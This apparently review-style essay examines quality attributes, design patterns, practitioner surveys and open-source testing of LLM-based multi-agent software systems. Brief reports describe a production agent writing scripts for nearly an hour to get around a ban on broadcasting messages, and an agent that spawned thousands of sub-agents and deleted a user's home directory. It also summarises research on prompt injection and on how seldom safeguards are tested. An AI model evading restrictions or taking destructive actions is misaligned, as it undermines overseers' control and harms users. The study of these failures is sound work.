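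For reliability, the papers deal mostly with wrong or missing outputs. When a search finds nothing relevant, AutoGen can ask the user for more context instead of stopping as a simpler system would. Infant Agent checks that the first and last lines of a proposed edit match the expected text before it changes a file. Availability, recoverability and run-to-run consistency do not appear, but the ISO scheme has no heading for run-to-run consistency, so the count cannot show how many designers considered it.

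Stated concern for reliability also varies by task, and is less common for systems that change existing software than for those that generate code. In the study's table of tasks and attributes, 23 of the 49 code-generation papers name reliability as a concern, compared with 5 of the 27 papers on locating faults, repairing programs or maintaining software. Some of that gap may be chance, and designers of repair systems may treat a failed repair as a matter of correctness rather than reliability.

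Concern for efficiency varies with the task in a way that is easier to explain. Half of the fault-localisation papers consider resource use, compared with about a quarter of those on code generation. Cai and colleagues point out that a bug report may describe a symptom without identifying the faulty code, so the agents have to search the repository for it, and each file they read costs money. A self-contained programming problem needs no such search. Time matters more often in systems that develop or maintain whole programs, where agents may have to wait for each other or for a build to finish.

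Only 12.3 per cent of the papers in the later count consider scalability, although He and colleagues, who reviewed 71 papers, list it among the benefits of multi-agent systems, along with greater reliability. They call these systems scalable because designers can add agents for new technologies and reassign work as a project changes. The term also has other meanings. In SoA, a coordinating agent divides a large function into smaller ones and gives them to additional agents. This lets the system write longer programs, but doesn't show that it could handle a hundred separate requests at once.

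Nine of the ten security papers concern confidentiality, and some of those may have been counted because security is their subject. One system repairs access-control faults in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), and another paper shows that agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities. Neither makes the agents themselves secure, so the figure of 9.4 per cent may overstate how many designers tried to protect their own systems. None of the 12 papers added in the revision raised the total.

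### No category for safety

The final coding uses eight of the nine ISO characteristics and leaves out safety. The first version of the study used the same eight.

The gap also appears in systems whose mistakes could injure someone. LLM4PLC writes programs for industrial controllers, and its entries in the study are functional correctness, time behaviour and faultlessness. GoNoGo, the system for automotive releases, has entries for functional correctness, functional appropriateness and time behaviour. The boiler patch that raised the temperature limit could be described as having all these qualities, because it did what the bug report asked, promptly and without a fault.

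Part of the gap may come from how the researchers sorted the papers. One code-generation system has a separate agent that monitors sensitive tasks and decides whether they are malicious, and the researchers listed this under confidentiality. In OptiGuide, an application built on AutoGen, a Safeguard agent must clear code before another agent runs it, and they listed this under integrity. Either could reasonably be called a safety measure, but moving both would still put only two of the 106 papers under safety.

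Designers may also consider harm the responsibility of whoever uses the generated code. That is reasonable if an engineer reviews each program before it runs, but not if the agents can release a patch themselves. The counts do not show whether designers judged safety irrelevant, handled it without writing about it, or overlooked it.

### Design patterns and their links to attributes

Cai and colleagues found 16 design patterns. The most common, used in 49 papers (46.2 per cent), is role-based cooperation, in which each agent has a fixed responsibility. In MetaGPT, an architect agent defines how the components of a program connect and an engineer agent implements them. The boiler repair team also follows this pattern.

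Several other patterns are ways of checking work. In self-reflection, an agent reviews its own output; in cross-reflection, another agent reviews it; and in human-reflection, a person does. Among the papers that consider functional correctness, 33 use self-reflection, 14 use cross-reflection and 5 use human-reflection. Self-reflection is therefore the most common, although an agent reviewing its own output is the reviewer most likely to repeat the original misunderstanding. MetaGPT reports that early code reviews missed errors, so its engineer agent was made to write and run tests and revise the code after a failure. AgentCoder has a separate agent write the tests from the requirements. This removes one source of shared errors, but a test with a wrong expected result can still lead the programmer agent to break correct code.

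Other patterns concern tools and coordination. A tool-agent registry lists the available tools or agents so that an agent can find a suitable one. In hierarchical coordination, a few agents try the task first, and the system brings in more agents and tools only if those agents fail. Only 3 of the 94 papers in the first version use voting, which is consistent with patches being hard to vote on.

The study reports which patterns appear alongside which attributes. These figures are easy to misread because a common pattern will appear often beside every attribute. The last column below, calculated from the study's counts, therefore adds a comparison with papers that do not consider the attribute.

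| Attribute (number of papers) | Pattern | Share of these papers that use it | Share of all other papers that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness (97) | Self-reflection | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| Modularity (53) | Role-based cooperation | 67.9% | 24.5% |
| Resource utilisation (29) | Role-based cooperation | 55.2% | 42.9% |
| Time behaviour (29) | Self-reflection | 51.7% | 27.3% |
| Fault tolerance (24) | Role-based cooperation | 41.7% | 47.6% |
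| Fault tolerance (24) | Self-reflection | 41.7% | 31.7% |
| Adaptability (21) | Self-reflection | 52.4% | 29.4% |
| Scalability (13) | Role-based cooperation | 53.8% | 45.2% |

Only the link between role-based cooperation and modularity clearly stands out. If the two were unrelated, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 samples. The links between self-reflection and time behaviour or adaptability are suggestive, but 16 patterns and 19 sub-characteristics make 304 possible pairs, and some gaps of that size would appear by chance.

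Another weakness of the modularity link is that the labels "role-based cooperation" and "modularity" partly describe the same thing. If a designer writes that each agent has its own responsibility, a reader could reasonably record both. That could produce a strong association even if role-based systems were no easier to change. Cai and colleagues plausibly suggest that separate roles can confine a change to one agent, but they make clear that their study does not support causal conclusions. Testing this mechanism would require changing an agent and recording what else had to change.

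It would also be wrong to conclude from the first row that self-reflection does not improve correctness. Only nine papers do not consider correctness, so the comparison has almost no statistical power, and correctness cannot help explain why designers choose different patterns. Even if all 36 papers that use self-reflection had considered correctness, the share in the third column would have risen only to 37.1 per cent.

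The figure for time behaviour is more surprising, because each round of self-reflection takes at least one more model call. One explanation in the study comes from a program-repair system that used the results of running failed programs to revise them, and reached similar accuracy with fewer independently generated candidates. Revision can therefore save work when a small correction is enough. But revisions must happen one after another, whereas a builder with enough computing power can generate and test many new candidates at once.

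### The catalogue's benefits and drawbacks

*Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, by Liu and colleagues, describes 18 patterns for agents in general and lists the benefits and drawbacks a designer can expect from each. It draws on a review of 57 academic and industrial sources and includes a decision model to help designers choose. Fourteen of the 18 patterns are also among the 16 in the study of software tasks, which adds hierarchical coordination and a layered form of cooperation.

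For role-based cooperation, the catalogue lists division of labour, fault tolerance, scalability and accountability as benefits, and overhead as the drawback. The listed benefits match the 106 papers poorly. Papers concerned with fault tolerance use the pattern slightly less often than other papers do, and the difference for scalability is too small to interpret with 13 papers. The pattern's strong link is with modularity, which the catalogue does not list as a benefit. This does not refute the catalogue, since a pattern can have a benefit that designers do not mention. But the listed benefits and drawbacks are design arguments that still need measurements, since "overhead", for example, could mean one extra call or twenty.

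Only one of the 18 patterns, multimodal guardrails, has safety among its benefits. It checks a model's inputs and outputs, whether text, images or other data. It is also one of the four patterns missing from the study of software tasks. The software papers therefore lack both safety as a quality attribute and the catalogue's main pattern for achieving it, although OptiGuide's Safeguard does a similar job under a different label.

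Later work has added more patterns to the catalogues without settling which ones work better. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) has 46 patterns and shows how to combine them in a system that matches patients to clinical trials. The combinations include formal rules about what participants may and must do, so the paper comes closer to addressing accountability than most software papers. *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026) argues that existing catalogues lack a theoretical basis. A better theory might reduce overlap between patterns, but designers would still need to compare them on the same tasks. *LLM-Based Agentic Systems for Software Engineering* (2026) leaves such comparisons to future work, including a comparison of planner-executor pairs with loops in which an agent refines its own output.

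### Attributes considered together

Of the 106 papers, 51 consider performance efficiency, 55 consider maintainability, and 23 consider both. If the two concerns were unrelated, about 26 papers would consider both (51 × 55 ÷ 106 = 26.5). The difference is well within chance, so it is not evidence that designers tend either to weigh the trade-off between efficiency and maintainability or to choose one concern over the other.

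A paper can discuss two qualities, such as the modularity of its agents and their low running cost, without examining any trade-off between them. MegaAgent's designers came closer to testing a trade-off when they compared two versions of a system that develops computer games. Seven agents took 800 seconds when groups could work in parallel and 4,505 seconds when they had to work in sequence. But completion time alone doesn't show whether parallel work caused more conflicts between the agents' code or made the system harder to debug.

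To make such comparisons fairer, Cai and colleagues recommend dividing the cost of all attempts, including failures and retries, by the number of tasks completed successfully. If a hundred attempted repairs cost £200 and 80 succeed, each success costs £2.50. If adding a second approver raises the bill to £240 without changing the number of successes, each costs £3, and the builder can decide whether stopping dangerous patches is worth the extra 50 pence per success. The researchers also recommend comparing an elaborate workflow with a simpler one on the same budget, and recording how much effort it takes to modify each version. They based these recommendations on examples in the papers and did not test them.

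### Later reviews and other fields

Safety is much more prominent in reviews that look beyond software development. Al-Refai and colleagues, who cover critical systems, use it as one of their main criteria for comparing designs. They ask whether an agent's actions stay within physical, legal and procedural limits, even when its goals conflict or its information is incomplete. Evidence could include a hazard analysis, a runtime monitor, a fallback plan, or tests showing that the agent does not cross critical limits. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) makes safety and robustness one of its two core dimensions, with privacy and system security as the other.

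However, these reviewers chose safety as a theme before they sorted the literature. Their attention to it shows that agent researchers take safety seriously, but not what share of designers do. Counting power-grid or medical systems with the method used for the 106 software papers might give a much higher figure for safety, and would help show whether the gap is specific to software tasks or applies to agent design in general.

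Security researchers have similarly studied problems more than they have built protection against them. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on the security of agents in general. Papers on attacks outnumbered those on defences by 3.9 to 1. About two thirds dealt with what reaches the agent, such as hidden instructions in its input. Only four papers (4.7 per cent) dealt with weaknesses in what the agent does, such as misusing tools or escaping from a closed test environment. These weaknesses matter a great deal for the boiler repair team, whose agents edit and run code.

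A second researcher independently coded 15 of the 85 papers in that review and agreed with the first on the type of vulnerability in 94 per cent of cases, which gives readers some grounds for trusting the review's categories. The review selected papers about security, so it cannot show how many designers of ordinary agent systems consider security. On a scale from 0 to 5, the papers averaged 2.9 for real-world applicability, the lowest of four quality ratings.

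For software tasks, *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026) also includes material from outside academic publishing. The project behind it involves eight Finnish companies with different requirements, and the review describes practical adoption as still at an early stage. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey from November, follows agent systems from requirements through to maintenance. It treats quality as something developers must specify in advance and keep demonstrating as the system changes. In one example, developers needed evidence from the system's runs to determine which part to change to fix a problem with answer quality. The standard calls this analysability, which only 5 of the 106 earlier papers considered.

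## What practitioners report in surveys and interviews

Most of the systems in those 106 papers are research prototypes. To study systems with real users, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They found that teams make agents reliable mostly by limiting what the agents do alone and having people check the results, and seldom by retraining models. The findings concern agents in general, since none of the 47 survey questions covered how many agents a system contains.

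### Who took part

Of the 20 interviewed teams, 14 had a system in full production and 6 were running a final pilot. Their systems process insurance claims, provide voice services, explore chemical data and diagnose faults in online services, among other jobs. The researchers began with teams in their own professional network, then widened the search. At least three researchers coded each interview independently. They advertised the survey at a Berkeley conference, through an online course, at a meetup and on social media. They based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot.

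Nearly every question was optional, so questions drew between 22 and 69 answers about deployed systems. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and some companies could not take part because of their policies. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

The main results also exclude failed projects. If those projects had equally short workflows, short workflows do not explain why the other systems reached users. The full survey includes prototypes and research systems, which tended to run for more steps before needing a person, but they often had a different purpose too.

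### Autonomy, scale and speed

| Practice | Deployed systems | How it may help reliability | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 steps before user input | 41 of 60 (68%) | Errors have fewer steps in which to build up | Autonomy: someone must keep returning to the job |
| People check outputs | 23 of 31 (74%) | An expert can catch errors that software misses | Scalability: checking time grows with the workload |
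| Response times of minutes or more | 35 of 53 (66%) | The system has time for extra calls and checks | Speed: users wait longer |

A step is a single action, such as calling a model or using a tool. Of the 60 systems, 28 run for at most four steps before they need input and 13 run for five to ten. Another 10 run for tens of steps, and 4 have no limit. At the 95 per cent accuracy per step assumed earlier, four steps in a row all succeed 81 per cent of the time, and thirty in a row only 21 per cent. An engineer who corrects the work after every fourth step can stop an early mistake from affecting later steps.

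Interviewees told Pan and colleagues that they set such limits to keep the system reliable and control time and cost. The survey figure is weaker evidence of this, because a system with an easy task may finish in four steps without a limit. A follow-up question listed problem complexity and unpredictable planning as possible explanations, alongside preset limits.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, read the ten-step figure as a sign of what models could not yet do. They tested models from late 2025 on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop, and the best model failed about 40 per cent of them. Newer models have since outperformed these. Teams should now be relaxing their limits if they set them mainly because models were weak, but they may keep them if they mainly wanted control and predictable costs. Surveying similar teams again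 would help to show which reason mattered more.

Of 31 respondents, 23 used at least one manual evaluation method, such as expert review or deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and 16 used automated checks by models, such as a language model that judges outputs. Pan and colleagues describe the first group as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick every method they used, so the figure doesn't show which method they relied on most.

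In seven of the 20 interview cases, a language model judges answers while the system is running. Answers that score above a set threshold go out automatically, and the rest go to an expert. Experts also re-check a fixed share of the accepted answers, such as 5 per cent. If the sample is large enough, these re-checks let a team estimate how many errors its judge misses. If 2 per cent of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain no wrong answers about 36 per cent of the time.

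Human checking is hard to scale. If an engineer needs six minutes to check each boiler patch, a hundred patches take ten hours, however many agents the repair team adds. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that some software teams had reached this limit by 2026. It draws on interviews with 20 builders of software-engineering agents, held between February and May, and on 80 survey responses. One interviewee said that a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had "started to give up" reading them. Another described a backlog of unreviewed changes.

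Slow responses are a minor problem for most teams. Interviewees told Pan and colleagues that an agent that takes minutes is still about ten times faster than a person doing the same job, and 15 of the 20 systems can work in the background. The other five must respond in real time, which leaves little time for extra checks. These include voice agents, for which delay was the main challenge. Of 27 survey respondents, 16 called delay a marginal problem and only 4 called it very serious.

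These answers show what teams do and the reasons they give, but they do not measure the trade-offs. Only 12 of 31 respondents had compared their system with a non-agent alternative.

### Security through restriction

Twenty of 29 respondents said their system retrieves confidential or other non-public data. Even so, Pan and colleagues found that teams regarded security as manageable, because they restrict where agents work and what they may do. Many deploy an agent to their own employees first, so mistakes stay inside the company and a colleague can step in. One agent that diagnoses faults in online services only suggests fixes, and an engineer decides which to carry out. A healthcare team relies partly on contracts with its model providers. These contracts give it legal protection but don't prevent a leak.

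Such restrictions reduce what the system can do. The fault-diagnosis agent, for example, cannot repair a service at night while the engineer is asleep. Lee, He and colleagues found the same conflict in interviews with 35 developers of agent products (*The Perils of Agency*, 2026). The developers often controlled risks by reducing the autonomy or narrowing the goals that made their agents useful, and they lacked reliable ways to tell whether the controls worked. All 35 developers worked at IBM, as did the three researchers who coded the interviews.

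Restrictions written only into an agent's instructions are weak. One IBM developer said such rules were "not really constraints" because agents could violate them. An interviewee told Lyu and colleagues about an agent in production that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a ban on broadcasting messages. About 81 per cent of their survey respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, for example by intercepting tool calls, granting minimal permissions or requiring a person's approval. This agrees with the principle of least privilege, although the rating reflects respondents' opinions, not how many incidents such limits prevent.

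### Why most teams have no benchmark

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, only 5 of which had built a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers). The other 15 relied on user feedback, monitoring of the running system, or A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results.

Some teams had practical reasons for not relying on benchmarks. Regulated fields such as insurance underwriting have little public data, so experts have to write the test cases by hand. One team took months to write its first 40 or so scenarios and six more to reach about 100. With 40 scenarios, a rise from 80 to 90 per cent is only four more successes, which could easily be chance. A company that builds voice agents adapts each one to a client's products, tools and dialect, so a single benchmark would not cover most of its work.

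Teams also sometimes learn the correct answer too late to use it to check an agent's work. An AI agent's mistake in insurance may become visible only when the insurer loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. Software teams can check code by compiling it and running tests, but three teams still struggled to fit agents into their automated test pipelines, because the agents' behaviour varied and programs could not easily judge the output. None of the 20 teams reported using a standard availability target such as "five nines", which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. They concentrated on whether answers were correct, so what they call reliability is often what ISO calls functional correctness.

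*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), based on interviews with 19 practitioners who develop language-model products, calls evaluation a key bottleneck. Of the 20 builders Lyu and colleagues interviewed, 18 lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good. One got different scores from two runs of the same model and software, which made it hard to tell a new fault from random variation. Repeating the tests would help, but the interviewee said running them after every code change would cost too much.

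Some of these builders were nevertheless investing heavily in evaluation. One described building benchmarks for "almost every feature", and teams increasingly defined their tests early and used them to guide development. The two studies cover different groups, so this doesn't necessarily show progress since 2025. Lyu and colleagues spoke only to builders of software-engineering agents, and 15 of the 20 worked for large technology companies, which can better afford benchmarks.

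### Reliability and safety in the rankings

Pan and colleagues call reliability the top development challenge. It would be easy to conclude that practitioners rank it above safety, but the survey question cannot support this. Respondents sorted five categories by their importance for development and deployment:

| Category | Contents | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|
| Core technical performance | Robustness and reliability; scalability; real-time responsiveness; resource constraints | 11 of 29 |
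| Compliance and user trust | Privacy; user trust and adoption; regulatory compliance | 5 of 29 |
| Transparency and governance | Explainability; bias and fairness; accountability | 1 of 29 |
| Data and model integrity | Data quality; changes in data or tasks; versioning and reproducibility | 12 of 29, together with the next row |
| System integration and validation | Links to older systems; testing; security | See above |

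The survey did not list safety as an answer option. The word appeared only in a note defining regulatory compliance as meeting legal standards for "autonomy, safety, and transparency". A respondent worried about overheating boilers could have recorded that concern under reliability, accountability or compliance.

Respondents also could not choose reliability alone, so someone who cared mostly about computing costs or response times would have put the same category first. With only 29 answers, the true share that would rank this category first could be anywhere from about 23 to 56 per cent, even if the respondents were a random sample. The interviews are better evidence that reliability is a major concern, but they do not compare it with safety.

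Lee and colleagues' questionnaire has a similar problem because participants chose the three principles that most concerned them from a list of eight, and "Reliability and Safety" was a single option. The interviews were more informative. Developers prioritised risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption, clients' needs or the safety of production systems, and paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses. Nineteen of the 35 discussed inaccurate models, and eight the difficulty of reproducing an agent's behaviour.

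*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which examined documentation for 30 deployed agents, also found that enterprise platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security. Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails, though some may have undocumented ones.

The most direct evidence of a conflict comes from Lyu and colleagues, some of whose interviewees said that teams hesitated to add safeguards that might reduce performance, even when they recognised the danger. "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed," one said. This suggests that software teams sometimes put performance ahead of safety, but it does not show how often, or whether the same teams would also sacrifice safety for reliability.

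### When the base model changes

Pan and colleagues found that switching to a newer model can break a working system. Teams adjust their prompts, tests and surrounding software to how a particular model behaves, and a better model may behave differently. Some teams, including one that builds agents to assist with software development from start to finish, therefore keep an old model running alongside its replacement. This preserves familiar behaviour, but the team then has two models to test and maintain.

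Upgrades also influence how teams build agents. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 14 used models without further training them. Interviewees said such training was hard and easily undone by a model upgrade, so some teams accept a less specialised model in exchange for easier maintenance.

Lyu and colleagues use the phrase "change nothing, change everything" for a more awkward case, in which the provider updates a model and the agent's behaviour changes although the team has changed nothing. One interviewee said that workarounds written for a weaker model became "shackles" on a stronger one. Suppose the boiler repair team sends every patch back for a second attempt because its old patch writer often got the first one wrong. With a better model, that rule may waste a model call on almost every patch.

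They suggest separating lasting parts of the system, such as fast checks and context management, from workarounds for a model's current weaknesses. About 68 per cent of survey respondents rated this effective, compared with 81 per cent for enforcing limits outside the prompt. Support may be lower because it is hard to predict which weaknesses will disappear. These accounts concern whole systems, so they are not evidence for or against the prediction that changing one agent's base model will disrupt the agents that read its handoffs.

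### Systems with several agents

Little of this evidence separates multi-agent systems from single agents. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 13 of 22 systems used more than one model, but the number of models does not show the number of agents. A single voice agent may need a speech model as well as a language model, and four repair agents can share one base model. The interviews suggest that some builders move away from ready-made tools. Seventeen of the 20 teams had written their own software to run their agents. Two had started with frameworks such as CrewAI, which is designed for multi-agent systems, and later replaced them to depend less on outside code.

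Conference talks contain more detail about multi-agent designs. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138 practitioner talks from September 2024 to September 2025. A language model extracted claims from the transcripts, three other models checked them, and two researchers reviewed the results. The speakers described orchestrators that assign and check work, message queues that allow retries, and groups of evaluators that vote to make judgements more reliable. Some teams started their agents on simple tasks and gradually gave them more autonomy. The article lists these designs without measuring their effects, and conference speakers have an incentive to present successes.

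Practitioners' accounts of failures are closer to the earlier predictions about long chains and large teams. Developers told Lee and colleagues that systems built from layers of models, tools and agents accumulate errors and delays. An interviewee told Lyu and colleagues about an agent that created several thousand sub-agents, which overflowed their contexts, lost their instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

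More complex uses of agents are becoming common, according to companies that benefit from them. *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, published by Anthropic, which sells models for building agents, reports that 57 per cent of organisations use agents for workflows with several stages and 16 per cent for processes that cross several teams. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* gives the sample as more than 500 technical leaders. A workflow with several stages may still use only one agent.

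Su and colleagues also report a more cautious approach, in which builders start with as few agents as possible and add another only when they can measure an improvement. A team without a benchmark could measure this with an A/B test, but it would have to expose real users to the larger system before knowing whether the extra agent helps.

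## What open-source projects test and guard

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark, and people checked much of their agents' output. Code repositories add to this interview evidence by showing which safeguards and tests developers have written. Four studies of open-source agent projects show that safeguards are common, but few projects test them against hostile input. Most tests check the ordinary software around the base model, not the model's behaviour.

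Public repositories don't include companies' private systems, or any tests and controls that open-source developers keep on their own servers. The samples are also skewed towards popular projects, and few of the results distinguish multi-agent systems from single agents.

### Several routes to the same power

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 agent projects that had at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026. Nearly half help with software development, and the rest include personal assistants, research tools and agents that operate a web browser. Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They recorded the ways the agent can act, the safeguards, the tests, and situations where untrusted text or a model's decision could lead to a sensitive action.

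Routes overlap when they let an agent do the same thing. The boiler repair team's patch writer could change the burner limit with a file-editing tool, a typed command that rewrites the file, or a plug-in connected to the repository. A rule that covers only the editing tool leaves the other two routes open. Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes in 152 of the 157 projects, and 142 of those 152 had some approval or authorisation control.

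| What the agent can do | Projects | With approval or authorisation | With a control specific to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach similar powers by several routes | 152 | 142 (93.4%) | – |
| Run commands on the host computer | 148 | 137 (92.6%) | Closed environment: 103 (69.6%) |
| Reach passwords and keys | 155 | 142 (91.6%) | Restricted storage or masking of secrets: 99 (63.9%) |
| Gain new powers from plug-ins | 144 | 135 (93.8%) | Explicit list of plug-ins: 105 (72.9%) |
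| Use a browser session | 119 | 110 (92.4%) | Limits on which sites it may use: 87 (73.1%) |

The approval figures count every project that has such a control somewhere, even if the control does not cover every route. The share stays between 91.6 and 93.8 per cent for all the dangers, as one would expect if the same general control counted in every row. The category is also broad, since it includes both asking a user to confirm a command and requiring a password from any program that contacts the agent. A password helps identify who is making a request, but it does not stop an authorised user's agent from running a harmful command.

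A control may also apply in one mode but not in another. In 123 projects, the reviewers noted that an action checked in interactive use might be available to the agent without that check through an automatic mode, a set-up script or another tool. They describe these cases as needing review, not as proven weaknesses. In a starker example, hexstrike-ai has a route that requires no login and can reach the host computer's command line, and the reviewers found no isolated environment to contain the effects.

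Even a control on the right route may not work. Dai and colleagues recorded whether a repository contained a mechanism, but did not attack the mechanism or measure its effect. People verified the candidate material that a language model helped to find, but the researchers did not calculate how often independent reviewers agreed, so small differences between the counts mean little.

### Few tests attack the safeguards

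Of the 157 projects, 95 (60.5 per cent) have tests aimed at security or safety. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests to check that it stays off prohibited sites, even when given a misleading web address. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has tests to check that it avoids destructive commands.

Only 8 projects (5.1 per cent) have tests with hostile input, such as a web page that contains hidden instructions. Such tests matter most in the 45 projects where Dai and colleagues found that untrusted text could influence a later command, file change or disclosure. Of these, 39 had an approval control, but 44 (97.8 per cent) had no tests with hostile input.

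A safeguard can fail even when its developers have tested part of it. Browser Use has tests that check whether it removes sensitive values from the results of its actions. But Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, found that a password could remain in the agent's saved history. The masking code replaced secrets in plain text and simple lists, but not in nested lists. The developers confirmed the fault and fixed it. Counting safeguards would not have revealed the fault, because Browser Use had the masking code both before and after the fix.

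Dai and colleagues recommend defining each control by what it protects rather than by the route to it. The repair team would have one rule for the burner limit, covering the editing tool, the command line and every plug-in. Each route would also have a test that fails if a developer removes the rule.

### Prompts, tools and coordination

Developers of agent software write many tests. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 15,964 test functions from 39 frameworks for building agents, including MetaGPT, AutoGen and CrewAI, and 110,891 from 439 applications built on such frameworks. They then classified random samples of 377 framework tests and 382 application tests by hand.

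Of the 377 framework tests, 112 (29.7 per cent) targeted tools and data handling, as did 149 of the 382 application tests (39.0 per cent). Only 18 framework tests and 19 application tests targeted the base model, about 5 per cent of each sample. Prompts accounted for about 1 per cent.

The four most common subjects of tests were coordination (the order of steps in a workflow), tools, visible outputs and logs, and operating limits such as timeouts and guardrails. Together they made up 65 per cent of framework tests and 75.6 per cent of application tests. Without tools, the other three made up a little over a third of the tests in each sample. The paper's abstract attributes more than 70 per cent of testing effort to tools and coordination alone, which is impossible for frameworks if all four categories total only 65 per cent. Coordination tests don't necessarily involve several agents, since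 a workflow may have just one. Hasan and colleagues put collaboration among agents in a separate category and found that developers seldom test it.

The figure for prompts points to a weakness. Suppose the repair team's approver is instructed to refuse any change to a safety limit, and a developer accidentally deletes that instruction. Every test of the tools would still pass. They could also pass if a provider updated the base model and the new version gave the instruction less weight.

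The 1 per cent figure probably understates how often developers check prompts, because Hasan and colleagues counted only Python functions in files that follow a common naming rule for tests, and some developers evaluate prompts with separate scripts and data. Dai and colleagues found evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks in 78 of the 157 projects they studied (49.7 per cent). Running a whole agent also exercises its prompts, although a failed run may not show which prompt caused the failure.

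These shares are imprecise for two reasons. The ten largest applications contained about 70 per cent of all application tests, and two researchers at first agreed only moderately on what each test was testing. A third researcher settled the disagreements in a trial portion, and one researcher then classified the rest. These problems could shift a category by a few points but could hardly explain a gap between 39 per cent and 1 per cent.

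A later study, *Tangent*, examined what tests in open-source agent projects are for. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), co-written by *Tangent*'s lead researcher, Rangeet Pan, reports the main result. Only about 7 to 8 per cent of tests concerned security, performance, resilience, privacy or policy compliance, and most of those concerned security. The article does not give the number of tests behind this figure or break them down by prompts, tools and coordination, so the samples from Hasan and colleagues remain the best evidence for that breakdown.

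According to *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), developers currently test agents mainly by running the complete system and judging whether it does what users want. This can be true even though Hasan and colleagues' collection contains more than 126,000 test functions, because developers test the tools and workflows separately and mostly test the model's decisions as part of the whole system.

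### How many faults the tests would catch

A project can have thousands of tests that miss most faults. Xiong and colleagues therefore measured how thoroughly the tests of ten large systems exercise their code. Each system had at least 10,000 GitHub stars, and five use several agents. They concentrated on code that depends on a model's output. In the repair team, this would include the code that reads the tester's verdict and decides whether to call the approver. Such code made up about 22 per cent of the lines in the ten systems but about 32 per cent of the branches (the alternative paths at each decision).

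They measured line coverage, which is the share of lines that run during the tests, branch coverage, which is the share of branches that run, and the mutation score, which is the share of small artificial faults that make at least one test fail. Suppose the repair team's software releases a patch if its tests passed *and* it changes no safety limit. An artificial fault might replace "and" with "or". A test that runs this line without checking whether the patch was held back would count towards coverage but still pass with the fault in place.

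| Measure | Average of ten systems | Lowest (RD-Agent) | Highest (Kimi Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage, whole project | 49.5% | 20.8% | 72.0% |
| Line coverage, model-dependent code | 44.3% | 5.4% | 92.8% |
| Branch coverage, model-dependent code | 41.2% | 6.7% | 83.1% |
| Mutation score, model-dependent code | 33.6% | 3.6% | 70.9% |

About 38 per cent of the artificial faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26 per cent were in code that the tests ran, yet every test still passed, so more coverage alone would not catch all the faults.

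The five multi-agent systems had an average mutation score of 32.8 per cent, and the five single-agent systems averaged 34.5 per cent. There are too few systems, and the scores vary too much within each group, to tell whether multi-agent systems have better or worse tests.

The researchers also examined 700 randomly chosen decision points in the model-dependent code. Tests tried every outcome (full coverage) at only about a quarter of these points and missed half of them entirely. Full coverage was most common for rules that allow or forbid an action (15 of 30 points), followed by the handling of tool calls (63 of 165). Error recovery had full coverage at 9 of 51 points. Full coverage was least common in agent orchestration (14 of 98), where tests never reached 62 of the points. Half of the systems have only one agent, so this category must include controlling a single agent's steps as well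 as coordinating multiple agents.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they have a declared format, so a developer can list valid and invalid examples. An orchestrator's decision may depend on ten earlier messages, two failed attempts and the current state of a file, all of which a test has to recreate.

Kimi Code, a coding agent, does much better. Its developers wrote reusable tools for setting up tests, including fake models that return scripted replies in the correct format and local servers that imitate outside services. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, also has many fake components, but they are less organised, so developers have to put the setup together again for each new test.

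HarnessTester, the researchers' own tool, automates part of this work by finding model-dependent code that no test reaches and having a language model write tests for it. Unlike earlier test generators, it also gives the model guidance and code that show what each part of the software requires from the others, such as the fields that a tool call must contain. With two hours per project, it raised average line coverage of the model-dependent code by 25.8 percentage points, to about 70 per cent. This gain was about three-quarters larger than that of the best rival tool on each project. Without the extra guidance and code, the gain fell by about half. Very large systems need more time. On OpenClaw, which has 851,000 lines, the mutation score rose by only 0.39 points.

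Coverage matters less than whether the new tests find real faults. The researchers collected 250 past faults that the projects' own tests had missed, and told each tool which part of the code to examine. HarnessTester's tests exposed 43 of the faults, at $1.80 per fault found, compared with 2 for the best rivals. Even with this guidance, it missed more than four-fifths of them. On recent versions of the systems, it found 122 real faults, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones when the researchers submitted their paper.

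These faults were all in the software around the models. A test with a scripted reply can show that the repair team's software rejects a handoff that lacks a test result, but not how often the real tester would leave the result out.

### Which quality attributes the tests cover

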